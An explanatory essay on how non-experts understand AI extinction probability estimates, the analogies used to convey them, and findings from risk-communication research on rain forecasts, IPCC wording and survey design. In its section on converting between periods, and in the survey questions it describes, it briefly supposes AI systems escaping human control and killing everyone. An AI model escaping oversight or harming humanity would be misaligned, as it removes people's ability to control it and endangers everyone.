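# How lay audiences interpret probability analogies for AI catastrophe and other extreme risks

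## Estimates of AI catastrophe and the comparisons used to explain them

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) estimate, as a percentage, the chance that it will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Specialists call this figure p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Nobody has lived through such an event, so speakers often explain the figure with a probability analogy, which compares the unfamiliar chance to a familiar one, such as the chance of being shot in Russian roulette, dying in a plane crash, winning the lottery or being struck by lightning. Most of their listeners are a lay audience, people with no special training in probability or in the risk itself.

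These figures reached the general public in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both posts. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September (Fortune, 2026).

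Neither the warning nor the number was new. Fortune (2026) counted at least four similar warnings since 2023 from more senior people, and said this one went viral because of its reach and political timing. Many viewers, though, were hearing the number for the first time. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". The presenter answered "Wow. Oh my god." The science writer Philip Ball complains in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the press hardly asked where the number came from.

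### What the numbers are

Some probabilities come from counting. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers gives a chance of 1 in 6, and an airline's accident rate is its accidents divided by its flights. Nobody can calculate p(doom) this way, because AI has never caused an extinction. It is a credence, a number between 0 and 100% that expresses how strongly a person believes something will happen and that the person should revise as evidence comes in.

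The software engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, thinks that people should not publish such probabilities at all. Epidemiologists who forecast COVID deaths had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and biological mechanisms that others had tested, while Hubinger had none of these. Gold argues that a journalist who hears "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will take it for the same kind of expert estimate. Hinton more or less concedes the point about evidence. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

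The closest alternative to counting cases of AI catastrophe is to find a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough that their frequency can be used to estimate the new risk. Freitas-Groff (2023) used this method to estimate the risk of extinction by 2070 from AI that surpasses humans in general, considering reference classes such as the impact of human intelligence or of corporations on the world. The estimate ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines and interprets the classes. This range spans a factor of more than a thousand, which makes it a poor substitute for a frequency. Freitas-Groff still concludes that concern about the risk does not rest on speculation alone, and that most reference classes do not support a probability of doom above one half.

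Gold has good reason to object to credences that listeners mistake for measurements. The case against giving any number seems weaker, because a warning without one leaves listeners to guess how large a chance the speaker has in mind, and their guesses may differ considerably.

Estimates differ widely between speakers. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former AI chief at Meta, gave a figure of less than 0.01%, or under 1 in 10,000, according to TechRadar's April 2024 article *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. In March 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk, whose companies include an AI developer, about the chance of robots annihilating humanity. Musk answered "20% likely, maybe 10%" and gave a period of 5 to 10 years, as quoted in *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of quotations from the campaign group ControlAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance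 of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25%. Hinton usually says 10 to 20%, but in April 2024 he put the risk above 50%. The higher figure is his own impression, while the lower one allows for the opinions of people who disagree.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, gave separate numbers for separate disasters in 2023: 20% that most humans die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% that humanity has irreversibly spoiled its future by then. Both are in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, says about 50%. At the top, the research leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, give extinction "upward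 of 90%" in MIRI's *The Problem*, on the condition that governments do not respond soon and aggressively. (There are surveys of AI researchers as well, whose interpretation is in dispute.)

### The comparisons in circulation

People who want to raise the alarm about AI sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading university textbook on AI, told the news agency AFP that governments were letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (reprinted in Fortune, 2026). The quote doesn't include a probability, but a single pull of the trigger in Russian roulette has about a 17% chance of being fatal.

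PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, publishes a *List of p(doom) values* that ranks well-known people's estimates alongside other dangers. One pull of the trigger in Russian roulette ranks just below Amodei's estimate. Ten pulls rank between the estimates of Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety. If the player spins the cylinder before each pull, the chance of dying within ten is 1 − (5/6)<sup>10</sup>, or about 84%. A gunshot wound to the chest and a year of weekly BASE jumps (parachute jumps from cliffs and buildings) are further down the list, and the yearly risk of a shark attack is last, below LeCun's estimate.

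The plane analogy has become popular since Hubinger's post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* invites readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-10 chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not know how to make it safe. The political commentator BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026) asks readers, *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*, and puts Hinton's 10 to 20% beneath the question. The danger in the Axios version lies in future aircraft, whereas the commentator asks about the plane the reader is about to board. Whether either version fits AI is debatable.

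People whose own estimates of AI catastrophe are small also use road deaths as a comparison. *AI might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance at 1 or 2%, which counts as optimistic in that community, and says readers are far more likely to die from AI than in a car accident. Such a claim depends on the period, because a person's chance of dying on the road is much smaller over one year than over a lifetime.

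Writers who are worried about AI use the lottery to correct bad reasoning about chance. *The problem* (2025), a MIRI document posted on LessWrong, addresses the argument that a good outcome is as likely as a bad one because nobody knows what a superintelligent AI would do. It compares this to thinking that a lottery ticket has a 50% chance of winning because it must either win or lose. The blog Slate Star Codex uses the lottery against sceptics who give absurdly small numbers. After a journalist suggested that a person's chance of affecting AI risk might be as low as 10<sup>−67</sup>, the blog's author replied that this was thousands of times smaller than the chance, in any given second, of being struck by a tornado, a meteor and a terrorist's bomb at once while also winning the lottery twice in a row.

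Comparisons with lightning and asteroids usually reassure. Some sceptics among effective altruists put the probability of extinction from AI within ten years at about one in a million, close to a person's chance of being killed by lightning in that time. Here lightning is a reference event, an event whose known probability shows the size of another risk. LeCun compares AI doom with an asteroid strike, and has also called it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Asteroid strikes lack the plain statistics of lightning deaths, and nuclear war has no agreed probability. But both would be disasters on the scale of AI doom, which makes it easy to follow LeCun's point that humanity already lives with dangers that are as bad and more likely.

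Whether a speaker's comparison alarms or reassures depends mostly on the estimate they began with. Someone who puts the risk at 10% chooses a familiar danger of about that size that nobody accepts willingly, such as Russian roulette. Someone who puts it at one in a million chooses lightning, which few people plan their lives around. Both comparisons can be arithmetically correct, and a listener who hears only one can't tell that the dispute is about the underlying estimate. Some comparisons hardly lean either way. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* ran Hubinger's estimate above the line "Just slightly less than the Jets' 2026 playoff odds", a joke about a struggling American football team, though such teams do sometimes reach the playoffs.

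### What a listener can get right or wrong

The 10% in the statement "there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years", a rounded form of Hubinger's, can also be written as 10 in 100 or 1 in 10. Recognising that these are the same chance takes some numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. So does seeing that a rise from 1% to 2% doubles a risk but adds only one percentage point. The statement means that there is a 10% chance that everyone dies, not that a tenth of humanity will die.

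A listener may misjudge the size of the chance. If ten people each gave a one-in-ten chance to a different, unrelated disaster, and all ten judged well, about one of the disasters would happen. On this estimate extinction is unlikely, at nine to one against, but as Axios points out, hardly anyone would accept a medicine, an aircraft or a nuclear plant that carried the same risk. Someone who comes away with "it won't happen" or "they say AI will kill us" has missed one of these two points. The presenter's "Oh my god" on *Newsnight* could reflect a correct understanding of one in ten or, just as easily, one of several wrong ones.

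The event and the period are also easy to lose. Coxon gave a deadline, the end of the decade, and no number. Hubinger gave a number and a longer deadline. Two days later the headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, joined Hubinger's number to Coxon's name and date, which cut about six years off the period, although the article beneath it reports Hubinger's estimate correctly. Briefly's *Shut It Down* described Hubinger as a former Anthropic researcher, when he still worked there. As for the event, a third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, had written of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what outcome could be similarly bad. Benthall starts from a standard formula,

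R = H × E × V,

in which the risk R is the probability of a hazard H, times the value E of what is exposed to it, times the vulnerability V of that value to the hazard. With extinction, E is about as large as it can be. But "AI", Benthall objects, is too vague a name for H, so a listener cannot tell what the probability is a probability of.

Listeners can also mistake a rough estimate for a firm one. According to Axios, people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear a safety alarm. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) compares the odds to a coin flip, but immediately adds that the 50% reflects unresolved basic disputes and is not meant to be precise. The coin is a slightly poor analogy for this, because its 50% is about as well established as a probability can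 be. Listeners can also make the opposite mistake and treat a guess as if it were zero. Hinton calls such figures gut feelings, but still would not call Hubinger's unreasonable.

Finally, listeners may misjudge what a probability implies about how to act. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) admits that he avoided the subject because he feared what believing in the risk would demand of him. He asks whether, if he came to think there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. He also shows that a small change in probability can matter, since cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation (the world's population multiplied by 0.001). But a person's estimate does not by itself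 determine what they do. Amodei runs a company that builds AI and Irving wants a pause, and the gap between their estimates explains only part of the difference in their positions. According to the companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a high p(doom) is also ambiguous, because it may come from someone who thinks the world cannot prevent the catastrophe or from someone who thinks the world can but will not.

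A listener can get any one of these right and the others wrong. For example, someone who read only Chen's headline could understand the 10% correctly but be mistaken about the date and about who gave the estimate.

### Informing and persuading

Someone who offers a comparison may want to inform, persuade, or do both. Informing means trying to give listeners an accurate idea of the estimate so that they can judge it for themselves. Persuading means trying to move their opinions or behaviour in a particular direction. Both are ordinary aims. A surgeon who explains the risks of an operation is mainly informing, and a campaign against smoking is openly persuading.

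Informing people and persuading them call for different tests. A plane comparison informs well if people who hear it can then say "one in ten, within ten years, in that researcher's opinion". It persuades well if it leads them to act, for example by writing to a senator, even if they have forgotten the number. The tests can also favor different comparisons, since the one that stirs people most may give them a false idea of the odds.

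PauseAI openly uses its list to recruit. The list ends with an invitation to join, whatever the reader's own p(doom). LeCun argues in the opposite direction. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", and worries about their effect on teenagers' mental health. Gowers says he is too uncertain to try to win anyone over to a particular view of the risk, but he hopes to nudge a few readers towards taking it seriously.

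## Stating the event, the period and whose estimate it is

Listeners can't compare an AI risk estimate with rolling a die or taking a flight until they know what event it refers to, what period it covers and whose estimate it is. The chance of a "plane accident" depends on whether a burst tyre counts as one. A healthy forty-year-old's chance of dying is well under 1% over the next year and practically 100% over the next century. And a 10% estimate is more informative when it comes from a forecaster whose past 10% forecasts have come true about a tenth of the time than when it comes from someone who picked the figure just before an interview.

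### What the probability is a probability of

People probably hear the chance of rain more often than any other probability, and it sounds complete. In autumn 2002, for *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what such a forecast means. Each person picked the most and the least appropriate of three readings: that it will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of the days like tomorrow. Forecasters mean the third, that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten.

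Two-thirds of the New Yorkers took a 30% chance of rain tomorrow to mean rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Only a fifth to a third of respondents in the European cities did. They most often preferred "30% of the time", and most often rated the days reading the worst. One respondent in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd".

When they put the forecast in their own words, most of these people restated three in ten correctly, but they disagreed about what it was three in ten of. Several people in New York and Berlin thought that three meteorologists out of ten expected rain. Experience helped very little. People who had lived with such forecasts for a larger share of their lives were likelier to choose the days reading, but the correlation was only 0.2.

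How much confusion researchers find depends partly on how they ask. In an older study of 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, mostly students, only 3% chose the answer that the percentage meant the share of the time it would rain, and 3% the share of the area. But 56% thought the forecast gave the chance of rain somewhere in the area, when it gave the chance at any given point. Gigerenzer and colleagues suspect that the "somewhere in the area" and "at any given point" options drew people because they were worded more fully. The time and area misreadings are not limited to Europe, however. The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) quotes the psychologist Susan Joslyn as saying that many people take a 20% chance of rain to mean rain over a fifth of the area or for a fifth of the time.

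Misreading a chance of rain does little harm. On average, people who chose the days reading would take an umbrella on an hour's errand at a 56% chance of rain, and those who chose the region reading would do so at 51%. But the time and region readings both imply that it will definitely rain tomorrow. The matching mistake about "a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years" is to think that a tenth of humanity will die. The expected number of deaths is the same, about 800 million, but a certain disaster with seven billion survivors calls for different plans from a one-in-ten chance of no survivors. This misreading is probably rarer than the ones about rain, because extinction can't be partial in the way that rain can. "Catastrophe" and "doom" can describe partial losses, so a speaker who uses those words has more need to explain what the percentage refers to.

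Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend that forecasters add a sentence saying what the percentage refers to. They describe a psychiatrist who used to warn patients that the antidepressant Prozac gave them a 30 to 50% chance of a sexual problem. Many of them thought this meant they would have trouble in 30 to 50% of their sexual encounters. When he instead said that three to five out of every ten patients have such problems, the patients seemed more at ease.

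Someone explaining an AI estimate can follow half of this advice. They can easily say that the 10% is not a share of the population or of the experts, but it is harder to say what it is a share of, since there are no ten comparable planets on which to count. A young woman in Athens came close to a solution when she told the interviewers, "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." Someone explaining the AI estimate could likewise ask listeners to imagine a hundred worlds in the same position as this one, with humanity dying out in ten of them. This describes the event correctly, but the speaker should make clear that the hundred worlds are imaginary.

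People can also attach a number to the wrong event when a message names two events or leaves one unnamed. In 2020 British health authorities described people over 70 as "at increased risk from coronavirus". They meant that older people were more likely to become severely ill, and the evidence did not show that they were more likely to catch the virus. Holford, Juanchich and Sirota (2022), in *Ambiguity and Unintended Inferences About Risk Messages for COVID-19*, asked UK residents what the phrase meant. In each of the first three experiments, with about 400 people each, some 95% knew that it referred to ending up in hospital, but between 55% and 60% thought it also referred to infection. In the first experiment, those who thought it referred to infection put an over-70's chance of catching the virus within 30 days at 47% on average, against 33% among everyone else.

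The researchers then tested a clearer message, which explicitly described the risk as one of severe symptoms. For COVID-19, in February 2021, 46% of people still read the risk as one of infection, compared with 53% for the original message, a difference that could be due to chance. For an invented virus called Xora, to which men were supposedly more vulnerable, the share fell from 74% to 19%. Holford and colleagues suspect that people had already settled on the wrong reading of the COVID-19 risk after a year of vague messages. This is plausible, although the two experiments also differed in other ways, and people knew nothing about Xora except what they had just read.

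AI estimates contain a similar pair of probabilities: the chance that somebody builds an AI capable of destroying humanity, and the chance that such an AI, once built, does so. Christiano's 2023 figures are conditional on somebody building AI that makes human labour obsolete, and MIRI's "upward of 90%" is conditional on governments failing to act. Listeners who miss these conditions will mistake the figures for overall forecasts and come away with too high a number. The Xora result suggests explaining the condition the first time people hear the estimate. For figures the press has already repeated many times, a later explanation may do as little as the one in February 2021 did.

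### Converting between periods

Hubinger's estimate covered a specific period, which journalists soon dropped or changed. The headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) includes the event and the speaker but no period. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" but a few lines later describes the estimate as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, as Chen's headline did.

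To see how much such a slip matters, one has to convert between periods. Let *p* be the chance of the event in a single period, which may be a year, a car trip or one pull of a trigger. The chance of getting through that period safely is 1 − *p*. If every period carries the same chance, whatever happened in the earlier ones, the chance of getting through *n* of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance that the event happens at least once is therefore

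*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* = 1/6 and *n* = 10, this gives the 84% for ten pulls at Russian roulette with a spin before each. Simply adding up the ten chances of 16.7% would give 167%, which is impossible. Running the formula backwards turns a total into a chance per period:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

If the risk is the same each year, a 10% chance over ten years is 1 − 0.9<sup>1/10</sup>, or about 1.05%, a year. That is like pulling the trigger once a year on a revolver with one bullet in 95 chambers.

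If the 10% covered only the period from September 2026 to the end of 2030, about 4.3 years, the yearly chance would be 2.4%. At that rate, the risk over a full decade would be about 22%. Moving the deadline earlier while keeping the 10% therefore more than doubles the estimated risk over a decade.

The formula fits Russian roulette exactly because spinning the cylinder before each pull makes the pulls independent. It is unlikely to fit AI risk as well. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that the AI systems of the next ten years will escape human control and kill everyone, and believes that if they don't, the danger will have passed for good. For this person the risk over a century is still 10%, but the formula treats each decade as another spin and gives 65%. Dividing a ten-year estimate into yearly risks is a fair way to show how big it is, but extending it beyond the period the speaker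 had in mind amounts to making up a new estimate.

Even when the arithmetic is right, the choice of period affects how people react. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) examined why so few American drivers wore seat belts. About one car trip in 3.5 million ends in a death and about one in 100,000 in a disabling injury, risks they said were too small for most people to bother about. Over fifty years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of being killed is about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury is about a third. Of the students who read the lifetime figures, 39% said they would wear a seat belt more often, compared with 10% of those who read the per-trip figures.

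People who say they will wear a seat belt do not always do it. Still, both groups had read about the same danger, and nearly four times as many people in one group said they would change their behaviour. A campaigner who wants to alarm people about AI can therefore quote the risk over the whole decade, and a sceptic can quote 1.05% a year, without either saying anything false. One way to choose the period is to match it to how long the decision lasts. Wearing a seat belt is a lifelong habit, so the lifetime figure seems more useful. For a law on AI, the period would be the years in which the law could make a difference.

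Both sides of a comparison need to cover the same period. The Effective Altruism Forum post that puts the risk from AI at 1 or 2% says that readers are far more likely to die from AI than in a car accident. Sandman (2016), in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, repeats a figure of one person in 9,395 dying in a crash each year, which comes to about 0.85% over 80 years. The post's AI risk is therefore roughly 100 to 200 times the risk of dying in a crash in one year, but only about 1.2 to 2.4 times the lifetime risk, so the claim is only just true over a lifetime.

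### Half of AI researchers

In 2023 the best-known number about AI risk came from a survey. Tristan Harris, a campaigner on the harms of technology, told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote much the same in *Time*, and other speakers used the figure to compare AI to a plane that half its engineers think may crash. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023) quotes both men and objects to their wording.

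The number came from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group. The group emailed about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied, some only in part. To fit in more questions, the organisers gave each person a random selection of them. Some received a broad question, which asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Others received a narrower one about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" leading to the same outcome.

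The median answer was 5% to the broad question and 10% to the narrow one. Together, these figures don't describe a coherent opinion. Every disaster that results from losing control of AI also results from AI, so the narrow event cannot be more probable than the broad one. AI Impacts offers two explanations. Different random subsets of researchers answered each question, so the gap may be noise. Or the researchers may have fallen for the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging a more specific story as more likely because it is easier to picture. People also tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and with only 162 answers to the narrow question, a few people who prefer 10% to 5% can double the median.

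Harris's sentence is based on the narrow question. An accurate version would be that in 2022, about half of the 162 researchers who answered that question gave at least a 10% chance that losing control of AI would at some point cause extinction or something comparably permanent. Harris's sentence also had no time period, because the question had none, so the risk it describes can't properly be compared with the risk of a single flight.

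Some objections to the claim also went too far. The fact-check cites a response rate of 4% as a flaw, a figure that comes from dividing 162 by 4,271. But most respondents were never shown the question, and a random subset of them is as representative as the whole group, though smaller. Katja Grace (2025), who has led every round of the survey, makes this point about the 2023 round in *FAQ*. She reports that, on average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

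A better objection is that worried researchers may be more willing to fill in a survey about AI. Grace's reply is fairly convincing. For the 2023 round, the team wrote to around 20,000 researchers, offered payment, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They got 2,778 replies, or 15%, and about 95% of the people who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines are unlikely to have taken part out of fear of extinction, and their median was 5%, the same as everyone else's.

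Some refusals did depend on opinion. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined because he thought they were written from a doomer's perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't explain how extinction would happen. Grace thinks such refusals are too few to matter much. The questions lump extinction together with disempowerment, however, and she suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small share of the probability.

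The 2023 round did give one group a deadline, "the next 100 years", and the median was 5%, the same as for the broad question without a time limit. Perhaps researchers think that AI will destroy humanity this century if it does so at all. Or perhaps they barely noticed the deadline, and newspaper readers may miss it too. The updated form of Harris's claim, given in the journal paper by Grace and her co-authors, is that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

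All these answers are at least three years old and predate most of the systems that worry people today. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has newer ones, which its panel of AI experts gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts answered separately for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

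| Median expert's probability of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

There is a 10% in this table as well, and it has little in common with Hubinger's. It runs to 2100, assumes rapid progress, and covers disasters that most of humanity would survive. An extinction within five years would count as such a catastrophe too, so an expert's probability for sudden extinction can't be higher than the one in the table. Someone who hears "experts say 10%" on one day and Hubinger's figure on the next could easily conclude that the two agree, when the typical expert on the panel is far less pessimistic. (More than half of the AI researchers in a later survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm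 over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. That is an opinion about policy, and nobody can turn it into a probability.)

### An estimate that nobody had made

According to the subtitle of an April 2016 article by Robinson Meyer in *The Atlantic*, a typical person's chance of dying in a human extinction was over five times their chance of being killed in a car crash. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, traced the origin of the figure for a journalist writing about the dispute that followed.

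The comparison began with an assumption in the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. To decide how much weight to give people who will live in the future, the review assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction, without trying to measure the danger. Ten years later, a research group called the Global Priorities Project wrote in a report on global catastrophes that the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1% chance each year, which was just about accurate. But the group also printed a full-page quotation in large type that called the figure an "estimate" and said that, if correct, it made death by extinction more than five times as likely as death on the road. Meyer's subtitle repeated the comparison without the "if".

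The arithmetic was sound. A chance of 0.1% a year is about nine times the 1 in 9,395 for car crashes, and both figures are for one person and one year. The events differed, since the group's report was about disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity and the Stern figure was for extinction. Sandman points out that this made the claim more cautious, because the smaller disaster must be at least as likely as the larger one. But readers lacked the source. The road figure came from a count of deaths, while the extinction figure was an assumption that did not reflect anyone's belief, and putting them side by side made them look equally solid.

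An estimate can be misreported without any intent to deceive. In 2004 a health economist at the US Centers for Disease Control entered assumptions about a moderate flu pandemic into a computer model, which produced an estimate of 2 to 7.4 million deaths. News media widely reported this as the agency's prediction for bird flu.

A scathing post on Tumblr exposed the extinction error. The Global Priorities Project published a correction with a link to the post, and Sandman thinks it did as much as anyone could reasonably expect. He also thinks the project's main point survives, because people take precautions against car crashes even though each person's risk is small, and they could do the same for extinction. That argument works without the 0.1% figure. *The Atlantic* rewrote its article and added a note saying it had presented a modelling assumption as a scholarly estimate. But the note gave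 the assumption as a ".01 chance" a year, or 1%, which is ten times too high.

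## Choosing between words and numbers

A speaker can state a probability as a number, as in "a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years", or as a verbal probability, which uses words such as "AI could kill us all" or "there is a real chance of extinction". Words come naturally and don't suggest a precision that nobody has, but listeners interpret the same words as very different numbers.

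### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 a board of American intelligence officials judged that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board, what odds they had in mind. Kent, who tells the story in *Words of Estimative Probability*, answered that he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was shaken, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80, and the highest was 80 to 20.

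With one ally on the Board of National Estimates, Sherman Kent drew up a chart that gave each phrase a number. "Probable" meant about 75%, "probably not" about 30%, and "almost certainly not" about 7%, give or take 5 points. Some colleagues liked the chart, others laughed at it, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

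On this chart, a 10% chance that AI will cause extinction is described as "almost certainly not." Hubinger would probably reject that as a summary of his warning. Kent noticed a milder version of the same problem. He wrote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but an analyst who calls it "improbable" will probably sound much more dismissive than intended.

### The climate panel's scale

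The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, adopted the kind of vocabulary Kent wanted. Its reports use seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and include a table that defines each as a range of probabilities.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested how well readers understand these phrases. They recruited 223 people from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each person read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimated the probability its authors had in mind, as well as the lowest and highest values they could have meant. One group got no help, a second could open the panel's table at any time by clicking a button, and two more saw a range printed beside the phrase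 every time it appeared.

| Phrase | Official meaning | Median reading, phrase alone | Median reading, range printed beside it | Outside official range, phrase alone | Outside official range, range printed beside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% | 67% | 53% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% | 46% | 37% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% | 49% | 36% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% | 73% | 60% |

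The "phrase alone" columns combine the first two groups. Without a printed range, most people misread the strongest phrases, nearly always as closer to 50% than intended. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The typical reader didn't distinguish "very unlikely" from "unlikely". The table that readers had to click on helped only a little.

Printing the range helped more, but half of the participants still gave at least one weaker phrase a more extreme number than a stronger one, compared with 64% when the phrase stood alone. Some of the confusion about "very unlikely" may come from the wording of the sentences. The researchers reworded four of them to get enough examples, which produced double negatives such as a claim that heat waves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. Anyone who missed the "not" would naturally give a high number.

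The main result held up in a much larger study. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses. In all 25 samples, people read the IPCC's phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that people read "very likely" as 62% on average, while the panel defines it as more than 90%. According to the journalists Verma, Howgego and Padma, 27% of people in the international survey understood the panel's meaning when they had only its table defining the phrases, and 40% did when the numbers appeared beside the phrases. The lead researcher told the journalists that respondents' own opinions of the event may have influenced their answers.

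This seems likely to happen with AI too. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is science fiction can read Hubinger's 10% correctly and still report a smaller figure when asked what he meant. To measure understanding, a survey would have to ask respondents separately what they think the speaker believes and what they believe themselves.

The panel could also change its definitions. Budescu and his colleagues built a scale from the meanings that Americans give to the four phrases in daily life. About 40% of Australian and British readers' answers matched this scale, compared with 26% for the official one. The panel's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are too narrow and too close to certainty for ordinary usage, and few people outside the panel take "very unlikely" to mean less than 10%.

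### Worse outcomes and higher numbers

Listeners also interpret a probability phrase differently depending on the event. "A good chance" of being assaulted sounds larger to most people than "a good chance" of rain tomorrow, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). In what psychologists call the severity effect, people read the same probability word as a higher number because the outcome is worse.

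The standard experiment is in Weber and Hilton's *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990). As Patt and Schrag describe it in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (2003), people imagined a doctor using a phrase such as "slight chance" about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer, and estimated the probability the doctor had in mind. Their answers depended on how severe and how common they thought the condition was. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither factor explained. Harris and Corner (2011) later found the severity effect with environmental risks.

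Other results are less clear. Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase, although readers gave "likely" higher numbers for extreme heat than for a rise in sea level. They note that the heat sentence was also vaguer, which could explain the gap just as well. In another experiment, about 1,200 North Americans read an intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Whether the forecast was that half of the civilians would survive or that half would die made no difference to how they interpreted "likely" and "unlikely". The experiment changed only the description of the outcome, not its severity, so it doesn't refute an effect of severity.

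No outcome is more severe than human extinction, which should lead people to read "a slight chance" of it as a higher probability. But extinction has never happened, and this base rate of zero should lead them to read the same phrase as a lower one. We can't tell from experiments on warts and sea levels which effect is stronger, and the answer may well differ between listeners.

Numbers reduce this problem but don't remove it. Windschitl and Weber, in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, gave people experts' numerical forecasts and asked them to describe how certain they felt without using numbers. Their answers still changed with the context. Patt and Schrag report an experiment in which people read a numerical chance of catching malaria on a trip and later tried to recall it. Those told the trip was to Calcutta remembered a higher number than those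 told it was to Honolulu. A listener who can easily picture a rogue AI may likewise hear "10%", feel that it is a lot, and remember 20%.

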